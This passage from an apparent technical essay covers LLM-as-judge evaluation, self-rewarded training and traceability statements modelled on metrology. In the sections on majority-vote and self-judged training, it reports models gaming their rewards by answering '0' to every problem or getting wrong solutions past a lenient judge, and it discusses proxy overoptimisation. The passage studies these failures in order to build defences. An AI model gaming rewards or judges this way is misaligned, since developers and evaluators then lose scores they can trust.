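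A second model can also review the first one's verdict. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested this on questions that contained misleading cues. When the cue was an appeal to authority, a second check by a Qwen model raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy from 66.5% to 74.0%. GPT-4o was the better checker on three of the four kinds of cue, so a developer would have to know which kind to expect to choose the best checker.

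A panel of judges is supposed to cancel individual errors by majority vote. If five judges each get 800 of 1,000 verdicts right and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 58 answers. But if 100 of each judge's 200 errors are on the same 100 answers, perhaps because a popular misconception makes those answers look right, and the rest are scattered at random, the majority is wrong on all of those 100 and about 10 others, or 110 in total. Adding more judges of this kind would never bring the total below 100. Three independent judges with the same accuracy would do slightly better than these five, with about 104 errors.

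A common way to express the loss is the effective number of judges:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. It gives the number of independent judges whose average verdict would be as steady. In the example φ is 0.44, so the five judges count as 1.8 by this measure. (The panel's majority does better than that figure suggests, because n_eff describes the variance of an average and not the accuracy of a vote.)

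Kohli found that nine judges counted as 2.2, and that the first five already provided 90% of this. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the figure to 1.9, because the best judges tended to err on the same difficult items. The panel was also no better than its best member:

| Task | Majority of nine judges (% right) | Best single judge (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, MNLI | 72.0 | 71.8 |
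| Sentence pairs, SNLI | 77.7 | 84.2 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7 | 91.2 |
| Choosing the better answer (RewardBench) | 92.7 | 95.5 |

Giving more weight to the accurate judges hardly helped. The first three tasks include many items on which people disagree, so some of the judges' "errors" are defensible readings. But the effective number was also about 2 on RewardBench, where the answers are more clear-cut. The comparison is somewhat unfair to panels because a developer needs human labels to find out which judge is best. Without labels, using a panel at least avoids the risk of picking the worst judge.

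A panel can still dilute favouritism. If one of five judges has a pass rate for a related model that is ten percentage points too high, the panel's average is only two points too high. But the choice of judges affects the results. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5% of the pairwise results compared with a panel that weighted each model family equally.

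Excluding each candidate's relatives from the vote can create a new bias, because different candidates then face different judges. Suppose judge A scores five points too high, judge B scores five points too low, and judge C is accurate. B and C grade A's relative, and their average is 2.5 points too low. A and C grade B's relative, and their average is 2.5 points too high, so two equally good candidates end up five points apart. The developer can avoid this by using only C for both, or by calibrating each judge against human labels before averaging. If the candidates come from every major model family, there may be no unrelated judge, which leaves calibration as the only one of these options.

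Excluding related judges requires knowing which models are related, and developers rarely publish which models generated their training data. A candidate with an unrelated name may have been trained on the judge's outputs. Calibrating the judge separately on each candidate's answers works even when nobody knows how the models are related.

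## Training on a model's own judgments

Self-rewarded training uses one model as both student and judge, whereas the preference leakage experiments used separate models. The model answers questions, scores its own answers and learns from the scores. It can score millions of answers that nobody has time to label. But each round of training also changes the judge, so error rates measured before a round may be wrong after it.

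### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, built a well-known version of the loop from Llama 2 70B:

1. The researchers trained the model on 3,200 conversation examples that people had written for Open Assistant, a public dataset. They added 1,630 examples of grading. To make these, they had an earlier version of the model grade answers that people had already ranked, and kept the grades that put the answers in the human order.
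2. A second, fixed model wrote new prompts in the style of the human ones.
3. The model being trained wrote four answers to each prompt.
4. It then scored each answer from 0 to 5, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The researchers averaged three scorings.
5. The best and worst answers to each prompt became a preference pair. If their scores were equal, the researchers dropped the prompt.
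6. They trained the model on the pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.
7. The new model went back to step 3. The first version produced 3,964 pairs to train the second, and the second produced 6,942 pairs to train the third.

Human labels enter only in step 1. After that, the model's own scores decide what counts as a better answer.

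Training a model repeatedly on its own judgments can exhaust the training signal. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran this loop with Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs of answers. The gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank ninefold over four rounds. DPO trains on the difference between the two answers, so the model learns little when they are almost alike. Wang and colleagues restored the gap by taking many of the rejected answers from the initial model. Their version won 29.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 19.7% for the ordinary loop, but a model judged those comparisons too.

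### From a win rate back to human labels

AlpacaEval 2.0 also supplied the headline result of Yuan and colleagues. GPT-4 compares a candidate's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The three versions of the self-rewarded model won 9.94%, 15.38% and 20.44% of the comparisons. Here is how the last figure connects to human labels, through both the test and the training:

| Link | Evidence for it | Stated uncertainty |
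|---|---|---|
| Win rate → GPT-4's verdicts | 805 prompts | None |
| GPT-4's verdicts → human preferences | A comparison by people on 50 other prompts | None |
| Tested model → choice of when to stop training | Claude 2's verdicts on 253 prompts | None |
| Training pairs → human rankings | The first two versions agreed with people on 78.7% and 80.4% of pairs | None |
| Human rankings → quality of the answers | The judgment of Open Assistant's contributors | None |

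For the first link, the win rate over 805 prompts has a 95% interval of about ±2.8 points, and the rise from the first version to the third is 10.5 ± 3.5 points. The choice of prompts therefore cannot explain the rise, but a bias in GPT-4 could. The average answer more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may have contributed.

The fourth link's agreement rate comes from a comparison in which people wrote the answers. In the loop, the judge graded its own answers, so the rate may not apply there.

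Sorting the evidence by who scored it gives a more mixed picture of the gain:

| Measure | Scored by | First version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo (%) | GPT-4 | 9.9 | 20.4 |
| MT-Bench, out of ten | GPT-4 | 6.78 | 7.25 |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging (%) | People | 78.7 | 81.7 |
| School mathematics, GSM8K (%) | Answer key | 60.3 | 57.7 |
| Science questions, ARC-Challenge (%) | Answer key | 57.5 | 53.1 |
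| Factual questions, Natural Questions (%) | Answer key | 35.5 | 31.9 |
| General knowledge, MMLU (%) | Answer key | 69.3 | 69.4 |

In the comparison on 50 prompts, three of the researchers judged each pair of answers without knowing which model had written which. Later versions beat the baseline by larger margins, as they had when GPT-4 was the judge. This is the best evidence that people would prefer the new answers, although a win rate from 50 prompts can be off by up to 14 points and the judges had built the system. The scores in the table measure correctness against answer keys, and three of the four fell. The loop probably taught the model to write answers that people and GPT-4 prefer, but not to be right more often.

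### Reward by majority vote

Problems with a short final answer allow a simpler reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B solve each mathematics problem 32 times. They took the most common final answer as the label and rewarded every solution that reached it. This works well when the wrong answers differ from one another. If a model gets a problem right 40% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the most common answer is almost always right, and rewarding it makes the model give the right answer more often.

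If the most common answer is wrong, the same reward makes the wrong answer more common. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derived how far each round can push it. Training usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from an earlier version of the model. If a share p of the answers matches the majority, the ideal result of one round is a share of

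p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, a share of 0.40 would become 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. Real training moves only part of the way in each round. The formula doesn't depend on whether the majority answer is correct, so as long as the same answer keeps winning the vote, its share tends to 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a similar proof.

A model can also raise its reward without solving anything. If it answers "0" to every problem, all 32 answers agree and earn the full reward.

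Shafayat and colleagues saw this happen when they trained on three sets of problems and tested on competition problems outside them. At first, accuracy rose about as fast as it did with true labels, and it peaked at roughly double that of the untrained model. On DAPO, a set of about 17,000 hard problems, the peak came after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of what training with true labels finally achieved. Then the reward jumped and accuracy collapsed. The model now wrote nearly random text followed by much the same final answer, whatever the problem.

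He et al. found a rise and fall in almost every setting they tried with Qwen3-1.7B. Their most stable settings only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps. They also tested rewards for the model's confidence in its own text, which failed in other ways. One reward multiplied the probabilities of all the words, so the answers became very short. Two others averaged the model's uncertainty over the words, and the model learned to repeat itself.

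The outcome also depends on the starting model. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that majority vote improved only Qwen models with extra mathematical training. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first but collapsed after 500 steps.

### Why wrong labels can still help

The early gains are surprising because many of the labels are wrong. When He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems chosen because nearly all the majority answers were wrong, it still got better at other problems.

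*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for how training can work even when some labels are wrong. Each training step adds up the changes computed from many problems and applies the total to the whole model. The changes from right labels share a common direction and add up, while those from wrong labels mostly cancel out if their directions are unrelated. The damage therefore depends more on how much the errors have in common than on how many there are.

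A judge that errs at random only weakens the training signal. Its pass rate for good answers exceeds its pass rate for bad ones by Youden's J, and only this difference matters, because this kind of training compares each answer with the average for the same problem. On average, the judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 would push the model in the right direction 70% as strongly as an error-free judge would. Wilson and colleagues prove this for the case in which good and bad answers have the same error rate ε, so that J is 1 − 2ε.

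The result changes if the errors follow a rule. Wilson and colleagues took one set of answers from Qwen3-1.7B and corrupted the true rewards in two ways. They then compared the direction of the resulting change with the direction under true rewards, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite:

| Share of wrong rewards | Wrong at random | Wrong according to the answer's length |
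|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

An error rate alone is not enough to tell whether a judge is safe to train on. A judge that got 20% of its verdicts wrong at random would slow training down, but one with the same error rate whose errors favoured long answers would largely teach the model to write at length.

Majority votes behaved like the random errors on all five models tested, but true labels did better in full training runs of 20 steps. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the accuracy of a single answer rose by 23.7 percentage points with majority vote and 26.2 with true labels. The accuracy of the vote among 64 answers rose by 2.6 points with majority vote and 9.9 with true labels. Majority vote mainly taught the model to give the answer on the first try that it would have reached by voting.

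These runs stopped long before the point at which Shafayat and colleagues saw collapses. Wilson and colleagues also found that the errors of successive steps were slightly correlated, so they built up a little faster than independent errors would.

### The self-confirming loop

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025, in the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning) describes how errors build up when a model is trained on its own judgments. A model that is confident in a wrong answer rewards that answer, becomes more confident in it and rewards it again. The paper measures three properties of this reward.

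*Noise* is the average distance between the reward an answer got and the reward it deserved. *Coupling* is how closely the reward follows the model's own answers, with 1 as the maximum. *Skew* compares two kinds of error:

skew = (reward withheld from right answers / reward given to wrong answers) − (right answers / wrong answers)

If every answer had the same chance of a wrong reward, the skew would be about zero. A negative value means the reward favours wrong answers.

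Suppose a model answers two problems ten times each. On the first, nine answers are right, so the vote is right. On the second, six answers agree on a wrong result, three are right and one gives a different wrong result. The vote therefore rewards the six wrong answers and gives the three right ones no reward, so nine of the 20 rewards are wrong and the noise is 0.45. The coupling is 1 because the reward comes only from the model's own votes. Overall, 12 answers are right and 8 are wrong, so the skew is 3/6 − 12/8 = −1.

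To separate the effects, Tan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic and deliberately distorted the true rewards. More noise slowed learning, lowered final accuracy and eventually caused collapse. At the same noise level, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than withholding rewards from right ones. Stronger coupling sped up learning where the majority was right and worsened results where the majority was wrong.

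Their remedy, called RLER, uses several models, two by default:

1. Both models answer each question eight times, and the program pools the answers. The most common answer in the pool becomes the label.
2. The reward is a mixture. One part is 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise, and the other part is the answer's share of the pool. The more confident the pool is, the more the first part counts.
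3. When confidence is low, the program trains on fewer of the answers that match the label and keeps more of the rest, in case one of them is right.
4. The models learn from different questions, which keeps them from becoming too similar. At the end, the program merges them into one model.

If the pool has a confidence of 0.6 and the leading answer has a share of 0.55, that answer earns 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.82. A rival with a share of 0.30 earns 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12, but would earn nothing under a plain vote.

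Tan and colleagues compared RLER with other rewards by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO. These are average results on six sets of competition problems, scored against answer keys:

| Source of the reward | Single answers right (%) | Problems with at least one right answer in eight (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| True answers | 38.9 | 55.5 |
| RLER | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| Co-rewarding, the best rival | 35.3 | 51.2 |
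| Majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| The model as judge | 13.4 | 22.5 |

RLER came within 1.4 points of training on true answers. It beat Co-rewarding by 2.2 points, but that lead is less certain because some test sets have only about 30 problems. The last column supports Wilson and colleagues' finding. After every kind of self-rewarded training, the model solved fewer problems than before when given eight attempts at each, even though its single answers were usually better. The two models help only where they make different mistakes, as with any panel of judges.

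### When checking is easier than solving

The model that judged its own answers did worst in that comparison, but the method has succeeded on other tasks. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A frozen copy of the model judged each solution without an answer key, and a program separately checked whether the solutions were correct. Accuracy rose by about 20% with the best judging prompt, about the same gain as when the program's verdicts were the reward.

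Countdown suits this method because checking takes far less work than solving. Given the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 7 and the target 19, one solution is 7 × 3 − 2. Checking it takes two small calculations, but finding it means searching through thousands of expressions, 7,680 of which use all four numbers. Integrals have the same advantage. It takes some skill to find that the integral of x·eˣ is (x − 1)·eˣ, but anyone who can differentiate can confirm it.

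Simonds and colleagues tested a model on the qualifying exam of the 2025 MIT Integration Bee after it practised on 9,000 generated variants of integrals. They checked its final answers by hand. It scored 43%, which they report as an 8% improvement, while GPT-4o scored 42%. This is weak evidence because the exam has only 20 problems, each worth five points. A more telling result is that a stronger Qwen model's score rose from 50% to 67% with GPT-4o as the judge, so a judge can be useful on problems that it often could not solve itself.

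The advantage disappears when checking an answer requires the same knowledge as producing it. A judge model cannot correct the date of a treaty's signing if it lacks that knowledge, and checking a competition answer without the answer key or a worked solution may mean solving the problem again. This probably explains much of the poor self-judging result in the comparison by Tan and colleagues.

A careless judge can also accept wrong solutions when they are easy to check. Simonds and colleagues tried four judging prompts on Countdown, and the model learned to get wrong solutions accepted with all but the most explicit one. In a study by He and colleagues, models also checked their own Countdown solutions. An untuned base model learned with one of two prompts, while a version tuned to follow instructions learned with both.

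A calibration set can easily miss such a trick before training begins. If one answer in 1,000 contains an error that the judge always passes, a sample of 400 answers has a 67% chance of containing no example. But on a problem the model cannot solve honestly, only the trick earns a reward. Seven ideal rounds would raise its share from 0.1% to about half, by the formula for p′ with β = 1. This may also be why Shafayat and colleagues saw earlier collapses on harder problems.

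For open-ended tasks, developers can divide one difficult judgment into easier checks with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge marks one by one. Gunjal and colleagues proposed rewards based on rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). The self-rewarding loop also used a simple rubric as its scoring prompt. With that prompt, the baseline model ordered 65.1% of answer pairs as people had, compared with 26.6% when the prompt offered a choice of quality levels instead.

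If specialists write the criteria for each question, those criteria link the reward to human judgment in a way that a general prompt does not. The judge can still misread a criterion, and the model can neglect anything the criteria leave out. Training on a rubric also gives the model the answer key, as the leaked key facts did for Crucible, so the final test needs criteria that were not used in training.

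### How far to optimise

Any reward that stands in for the real goal has a similar problem, even if a separate model provides it. A reward model, for example, learns from preferences between answers and then scores new ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" reference and had it label pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on those labels as proxies, then optimised a language model against one proxy at a time and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

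In one method, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the best. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in the gold score was close to

d(a − b·d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved from the model's ordinary answers, while a and b depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b). With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for illustration, the gain is 0.64 for the best of 4 answers, peaks at 1.0 for the best of about 150, and falls to 0.75 for the best of about 22,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with ln d in place of the second d. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more labels, reached higher gold scores.

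But the gold reference was also a model, so the researchers could get as many consistent labels as they wanted, which no human panel could have provided. It also means they measured how far a small model's scores drift from a larger model's, not from people's. If the gold model overrated long answers, for instance, people's ratings might have peaked earlier than the gold model's did.

### Anchoring the training to a reference

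Yuan and colleagues based their training loop on a fixed set of human examples. This gives the judge a reasonable start at a known cost, but nothing corrects its errors in later rounds. A developer can at least keep the judge fixed. Shafayat and colleagues had the model vote once on every problem before training, then trained it on those labels. Accuracy was about as good as with continually updated votes. Training was much more stable because the model could no longer raise its reward by changing the vote.

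Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the frozen model were nearly as accurate as votes from the current model but pushed the model much less in the right direction. This is compatible with the result from Shafayat and colleagues, who examined the accuracy of a longer run rather than the direction of training. The model may learn less from fixed labels at each step, but they may still be the safer choice for a long run.

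Mixing in checkable tasks keeps an outside signal in the reward throughout training. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) suggests this after finding that rewarding a model's own certainty helped with programming at first but risked reinforcing wrong solutions later. Suppose an honest model gets 60% of its answers right and matches its own majority answer 70% of the time. If a share s of the problems have answer keys and the rest reward matching the majority, its average reward is 0.7(1 − s) + 0.6s. A model that always answers "0" gets about 1 − s, so the honest model gets the higher reward only if s is more than a third. But a model that can tell the two kinds of problem apart could still solve the checkable ones and answer "0" to the rest, so the checkable problems should look like the others.

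Fresh human labels on the model's current answers are the most direct protection because they cover whatever the model has just learned to do. After each round, people could label 50 random answers that the judge passed. If a new trick accounts for 5% of all passed answers, the sample has a 92% chance of including at least one example. The labels would also show whether a fall in the judge's specificity is producing false gains. Once the developer trains on these labels, they are no longer an independent check on the result.

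The anchor that requires the least work is a reference used only to decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with true answers. Accuracy on the held-out problems and on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so stopping there kept most of the gain. Without labels, a sudden jump in the reward is a useful warning, since it came just as accuracy collapsed. The reference for stopping should be independent of the models. Yuan and colleagues used Claude 2 as the reference, which added a second judge but no link to human labels.

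Stopping at the best score also makes that score slightly too high. With 174 problems and an accuracy near 30%, the standard error is about 3.5 points. If ten equally good versions had independent errors, the best score would be about five points too high on average. The real bias is smaller because all the versions answer the same problems. The developer should still report the final accuracy on problems that weren't used to choose the version.

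## What a traceability statement should contain, and when it expires

An evaluator who has calibrated a judge and combined the uncertainties still has to report the chain in a form that a stranger can check. Metrologists already have one. Possolo and colleagues list what the provider of a result needs for every link:

1. a clearly defined property
2. a complete description of the measurement system
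3. a result, with a documented evaluation of its uncertainty
4. a complete specification of the reference at the latest calibration
5. a programme of checks on the measurement system, covering every time that matters to the claim
6. a programme of checks on the reference, covering the time of the calibration

A judged evaluation needs all six entries, plus two that a weighing doesn't need. The first records how the judge, the candidate and any model that helped train the candidate are related. The second states whether the developer used the judge's verdicts while building the candidate, which isn't a concern in weighing because a steel weight can't learn from the balance.

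### A statement for an invented case

Suppose a telecoms company tests an assistant that answers customers' billing questions. It collects 2,400 answers, and a judge grades all of them. Two billing specialists label 400 answers chosen at random, and a third settles their disagreements. The specialists pass 292 of the 400 (73%) and the judge passes 300 (75%), with 270 answers passing both. The judge passes 1,540 of the other 2,000 (77%). PPI++ gives this judge a weight of 0.57, so the corrected score is

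73.0 + 0.57 × (77.0 − 75.0) = 74.1%

Sampling contributes a standard uncertainty of 1.77 points. Earlier panels of the company's specialists differed by about 1.5 points (one standard deviation) when they labelled the same answers. Together these give √(1.77² + 1.5²) = 2.3 points, or about ±4.5 points at the 95% level. The statement could then read as follows:

| Entry | What the company reports |
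|---|---|
| Property | The share of the assistant's answers that billing specialists would call correct and complete, for questions that customers asked in English in September 2026 |
| Measurement system | The judge's name and dated version, its provider, prompt and settings, the version of the scoring code, and one verdict per answer |
| Result | 74.1% ± 4.5 points (95% level), from an uncorrected pass rate of 77% on 2,000 answers |
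| Reference | Specialists' labels on 400 random answers from this version of the assistant, under version 2 of the company's guidelines, October 2026 |
| Checks on the judge | It graded 200 fixed answers just before and just after the test, and changed 3 verdicts |
| Checks on the reference | The specialists relabelled 50 answers without seeing their first labels, and changed 2 |
| Relations | An older model from the judge's family wrote 30% of the assistant's training answers |
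| Judge's signal in development | The judge chose the best of six system prompts in August. The test questions and labels played no part |
| Validity | This version of the assistant, with this judge and prompt, on similar questions; review by January 2027 |

The interval is for accuracy on all questions of this kind, not just the 2,400 in the test, so the result is what NIST calls generalized accuracy.

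The relations and development history recorded in the statement do not bias the 74.1%, because the company labelled answers from the finished assistant, so the correction already includes any favour the judge shows it. These entries matter to someone who wants to compare the assistant with a rival. If the company had the same judge grade the rival and reused the same correction, the rival might lose only because it writes less like the judge. A company that does not know how its models are related, as can happen when it started from another developer's model, should write "unknown" rather than leave the entry out.

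Many reports replace most of this table with one sentence on agreement. The company in this example could truthfully write that its judge agrees with experts 87% of the time, but readers could not work out from that figure that the judge's pass rate was too high, or by how much.

Possolo and colleagues give a rule for inputs such as air pressure that can also decide which settings belong in the description. An input matters if changing it would change the figures in the reported result. By this rule, the description should clearly include the judge's prompt and the company that runs the model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, and that outputs can vary even at temperature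 zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. A run number in a log is not a substitute for these details. Similarly, customers like to cite NIST's test report numbers, but those numbers are not by themselves evidence of traceability.

The checks on the judge follow the practice of calibration laboratories. A customer takes the same measurements with its instrument before sending it away and after getting it back, then compares the readings to see whether shipping changed the instrument. The customer also tests the instrument immediately before and after the measurement of interest. With a judge, the risk is that the provider updates the model without notice between calibration and test. Having the judge grade the same fixed answers on both occasions would reveal a large change.

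Errors in the reference can damage some results more than others. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives an example from τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. When the test's answer key was wrong, an agent that was confident and right looked overconfident. Almost every agent's score for predicting its own success improved when the researchers kept only tasks they had verified.

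The reference may also be another model. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist that distinguishes between using a model to grade other models' outputs and using it to label text that later serves as an answer key. The second role is easier to miss. If a model produced the labels in the dataset at the end of a chain, the chain actually ends at that model, and the statement should record this.

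### What ends a calibration

Physical calibrations expire too. Possolo and colleagues say that laboratories have to re-examine traceability periodically, and NIST's reference material certificates carry an expiry date. Some of these materials last a long time. NIST issued a certificate for cast iron chips in 1999 and reissued it in 2019, after re-evaluating the uncertainties.

A judge's calibration can fail overnight, and usually because of an event rather than age:

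| Event | What may no longer hold | What the evaluator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The provider updates or retires the judge | The judge's error rates | Run the new judge on the labelled answers |
| The developer changes the candidate | The error rates on its answers | Label a sample of new answers |
| The developer optimises against the judge | The error rates, especially specificity | Label new answers after development ends |
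| The answer key leaks | The link between the score and the ability | Write new questions and a new key |
| Users start asking other things | The match between test and use | Collect new questions and label the answers |
| The guidelines or the panel change | The meaning of a pass | Have both panels label some of the same answers |

Results produced before a calibration expires remain valid. The 74.1% holds for the October 2026 assistant, but the company cannot apply the same correction to the December version without checking it. An expiry date is still a useful backstop, because people may miss some of the events in the table.

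### Systems that contain the judge

Dietz's *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (2026) makes the most general argument for expiry. It concerns whole fields, particularly search, rather than single developers. Researchers validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's on the systems that exist at the time. A good result encourages other developers to build the judge into their systems, as a reranker or a filter for training data. This does improve the systems, but the judge now has to score systems unlike those used to validate it, and part of each score reflects how well the system predicts the judge's verdicts. Weaker systems can then score highest, and companies and researchers may adopt them. Dietz calls this the co-adaptation spiral.

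Under the argument, a judge gives reliable numbers on four conditions:

1. *Independence.* The judge and the system do not share a model family, prompts or training signals.
2. *Decomposition.* The judge answers narrow questions that people can inspect, instead of giving one overall grade.
3. *Material that a model cannot guess.* People supply something, such as a list of key facts, that a model could not produce from the query alone.
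4. *Continuous human audit.* Every evaluation cycle has new systems and new human judgements.

Evaluators control the last three, but independence depends on what other people build. Dietz doubts the usual safeguards can restore it, because developers can copy them. If an evaluator uses a panel of judges, for example, a developer can rerank with a similar panel. Dietz argues that human judgement is different because nobody can embed it in a system as a reusable component in the same way. Validation scores therefore hold only for their "certification context": particular datasets, particular human judgements and a class of systems that met the independence condition.

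The individual steps have good support. Clarke and Dietz found that reranking with UMBRELA produced both real gains and inflated scores. It is less clear how fast the spiral progresses, because no study has tracked a judge's error rates across a field over several years. The claim about human judgement also needs qualifying. Developers routinely train reward models on human labels, and so embed a version of past human judgement, but they cannot embed labels that people have yet to give, which is a good reason to insist on fresh ones.

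The second condition is the most open to dispute. RAND, an American research institute, compared several ways of having models grade answers and found that breaking a grade into separate criteria consistently did worse than using a single rubric. Narrow questions may still be preferable despite lower accuracy if they let people see where a judge goes wrong. An evaluator with human labels can measure both versions without having to settle which is better in general.

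Dietz also notes that, even without copying, a judge can only tell systems apart on qualities it can detect. Once the best systems all have those qualities, their scores bunch near the top, even if specialists could still see large differences between them. Fresh labels would reveal the problem but would not enable the judge to detect those differences, so the evaluator would then need a stronger judge.

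### Changing the judge

Every evaluator eventually has to change judge models, often at a time the provider chooses. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights group, used a judge model in testing whether language models steer homebuyers by race. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) names the possible withdrawal of that judge, which would break the whole evaluation, as a significant operational challenge.

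To connect scores from before and after a change in the judge, the evaluator runs both the old and new judges on the same fixed set of answers. Suppose the old judge passes 620 of 1,000 answers and the new one passes 580. Both pass 560, only the old judge passes another 60, and only the new one passes another 20. The new judge's pass rate is 4 points lower, with a 95% interval of about ±1.7 points. Because both judges graded the same answers, only the 80 disagreements contribute to that interval.

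It is tempting to add 4 points to every later score. This works only for candidates of about the same quality. Say the old judge has the familiar sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.80, and the new one has 0.92 and 0.93:

| Candidate's accuracy | Old judge's pass rate | New judge's pass rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 48% | 41% | −7 |
| 60% | 62% | 58% | −4 |
| 80% | 76% | 75% | −1 |

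If a candidate improved to 80%, adding 4 points to its new score would give 79% on the old scale, where the old judge would have given 76%. The set should therefore contain answers from candidates of very different quality. If each judge's error rates are the same for all of them, the scores lie on a straight line, here

old score = 14.2 + 0.82 × new score

with both scores in percent. A link of this kind keeps a chart of old scores going, but it ties the new judge only to the old one. If the fixed set has human labels, the evaluator can do better and calibrate the new judge against them directly. Scores from both judges then refer to the same reference, and the old judge drops out of the chain. For an unchanged candidate this costs almost nothing, because the labels already exist and only the new judge has to run.

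The evaluator should make the comparison before the old judge becomes unavailable, or at least save its verdicts. The Network recommends keeping full logs of both the judge and the candidate. The evaluator can then run a replacement judge on the same answers months later, but can't find out how the old judge would have graded new ones.

The set has to stay secret. If developers trained candidates on its questions, new answers to them would be unusually good, and the set would no longer represent ordinary work. If the new judge had been trained on the answers and their labels, it would agree with people on those 1,000 items but might do much worse elsewhere, so the evaluator would overestimate how well it agrees with people. Secrecy is never complete, because grading an answer through a commercial service means sending it to the provider. The contract should at least forbid the provider to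 keep the answer or train on it.

NIST has started a programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, that relies on hidden data. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that it will grade models on exclusive data in selected areas. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme is voluntary and will expand in four phases, and NIST has warned against reading too much into early results from a few datasets.

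Even a secret set becomes less reliable with use. The keepers of the old metal kilogram faced a similar choice between preserving their prototype and using it. They used it only about once every 50 years, and Possolo and colleagues note that this made it difficult to keep the working standards traceable to it. An evaluator could compromise by replacing a fifth of the set at each change of judge and reserving a small part for rare checks.

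### The price of renewal

Judges became popular because they cost less than fresh labels. RAND found that its single-rubric method in several cases matched or beat graders without expert training, using less than a thousandth of the time and money. A traceable result saves much less, because people still have to label part of the sample.

Suppose each label in the billing example costs $10, including the second specialist, and each verdict from the judge costs one cent. The judge's 2,400 verdicts cost $24 and the 400 labels cost $4,000. Without the judge, the company would need about 630 labels, costing $6,300, to get the same sampling error. The judge therefore cuts the bill by about 36%, even though a verdict costs a thousandth as much as a label.

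The company could spend less by renewing less often. If it released a new version every month and labelled 400 answers each time, it would pay for 4,800 labels a year, or $48,000. If it labelled 400 once a quarter and only 100 in each of the other eight months, it would need 2,400 labels and pay half as much. Like the audits described earlier, a check with 100 labels could easily miss a false gain of five points, which would then go unnoticed until the next full calibration. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the company uses the score, which would be fine for deciding which of two drafts to develop further but poor evidence in an advertisement.

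Using the specialists' time better may save more than collecting fewer labels. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* argues that much current work wastes human expertise and makes the task so daunting that people disengage. It proposes that people identify the information that matters and leave most of the labor to models. In the billing case, a specialist could write down once what a correct answer about roaming charges must contain, and the judge could look for those points in every new version. This would reduce the grading work, but people would still need to check the judge, because it can misread an answer.

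### Current guidance

The American guidance on automated tests of language models, NIST's AI 800-2, appears to have still been a draft in early December 2026. NIST released it in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March, according to its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run the evaluation, and analyze and report the results.

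Several of the draft's practices would fill entries in a traceability statement. According to the comment from Princeton, evaluators should define what they measure, record their settings, share the evaluation's details and qualify their claims. The draft's advice on uncertainty draws on a NIST guide to expressing uncertainty in physical measurements. It names two sources of variation that add up: randomness in the model's answers and the choice of test items. A judge's error rates would be a third. In the billing example, as in the earlier uncertainty budget, most of the uncertainty came from the calibration and the human labels. The draft also warns that factors outside the statistical analysis, such as the prompt's format, can shift results systematically. NFHA asked NIST to add documented procedures for replacing a judge, which suggests that the draft had none.

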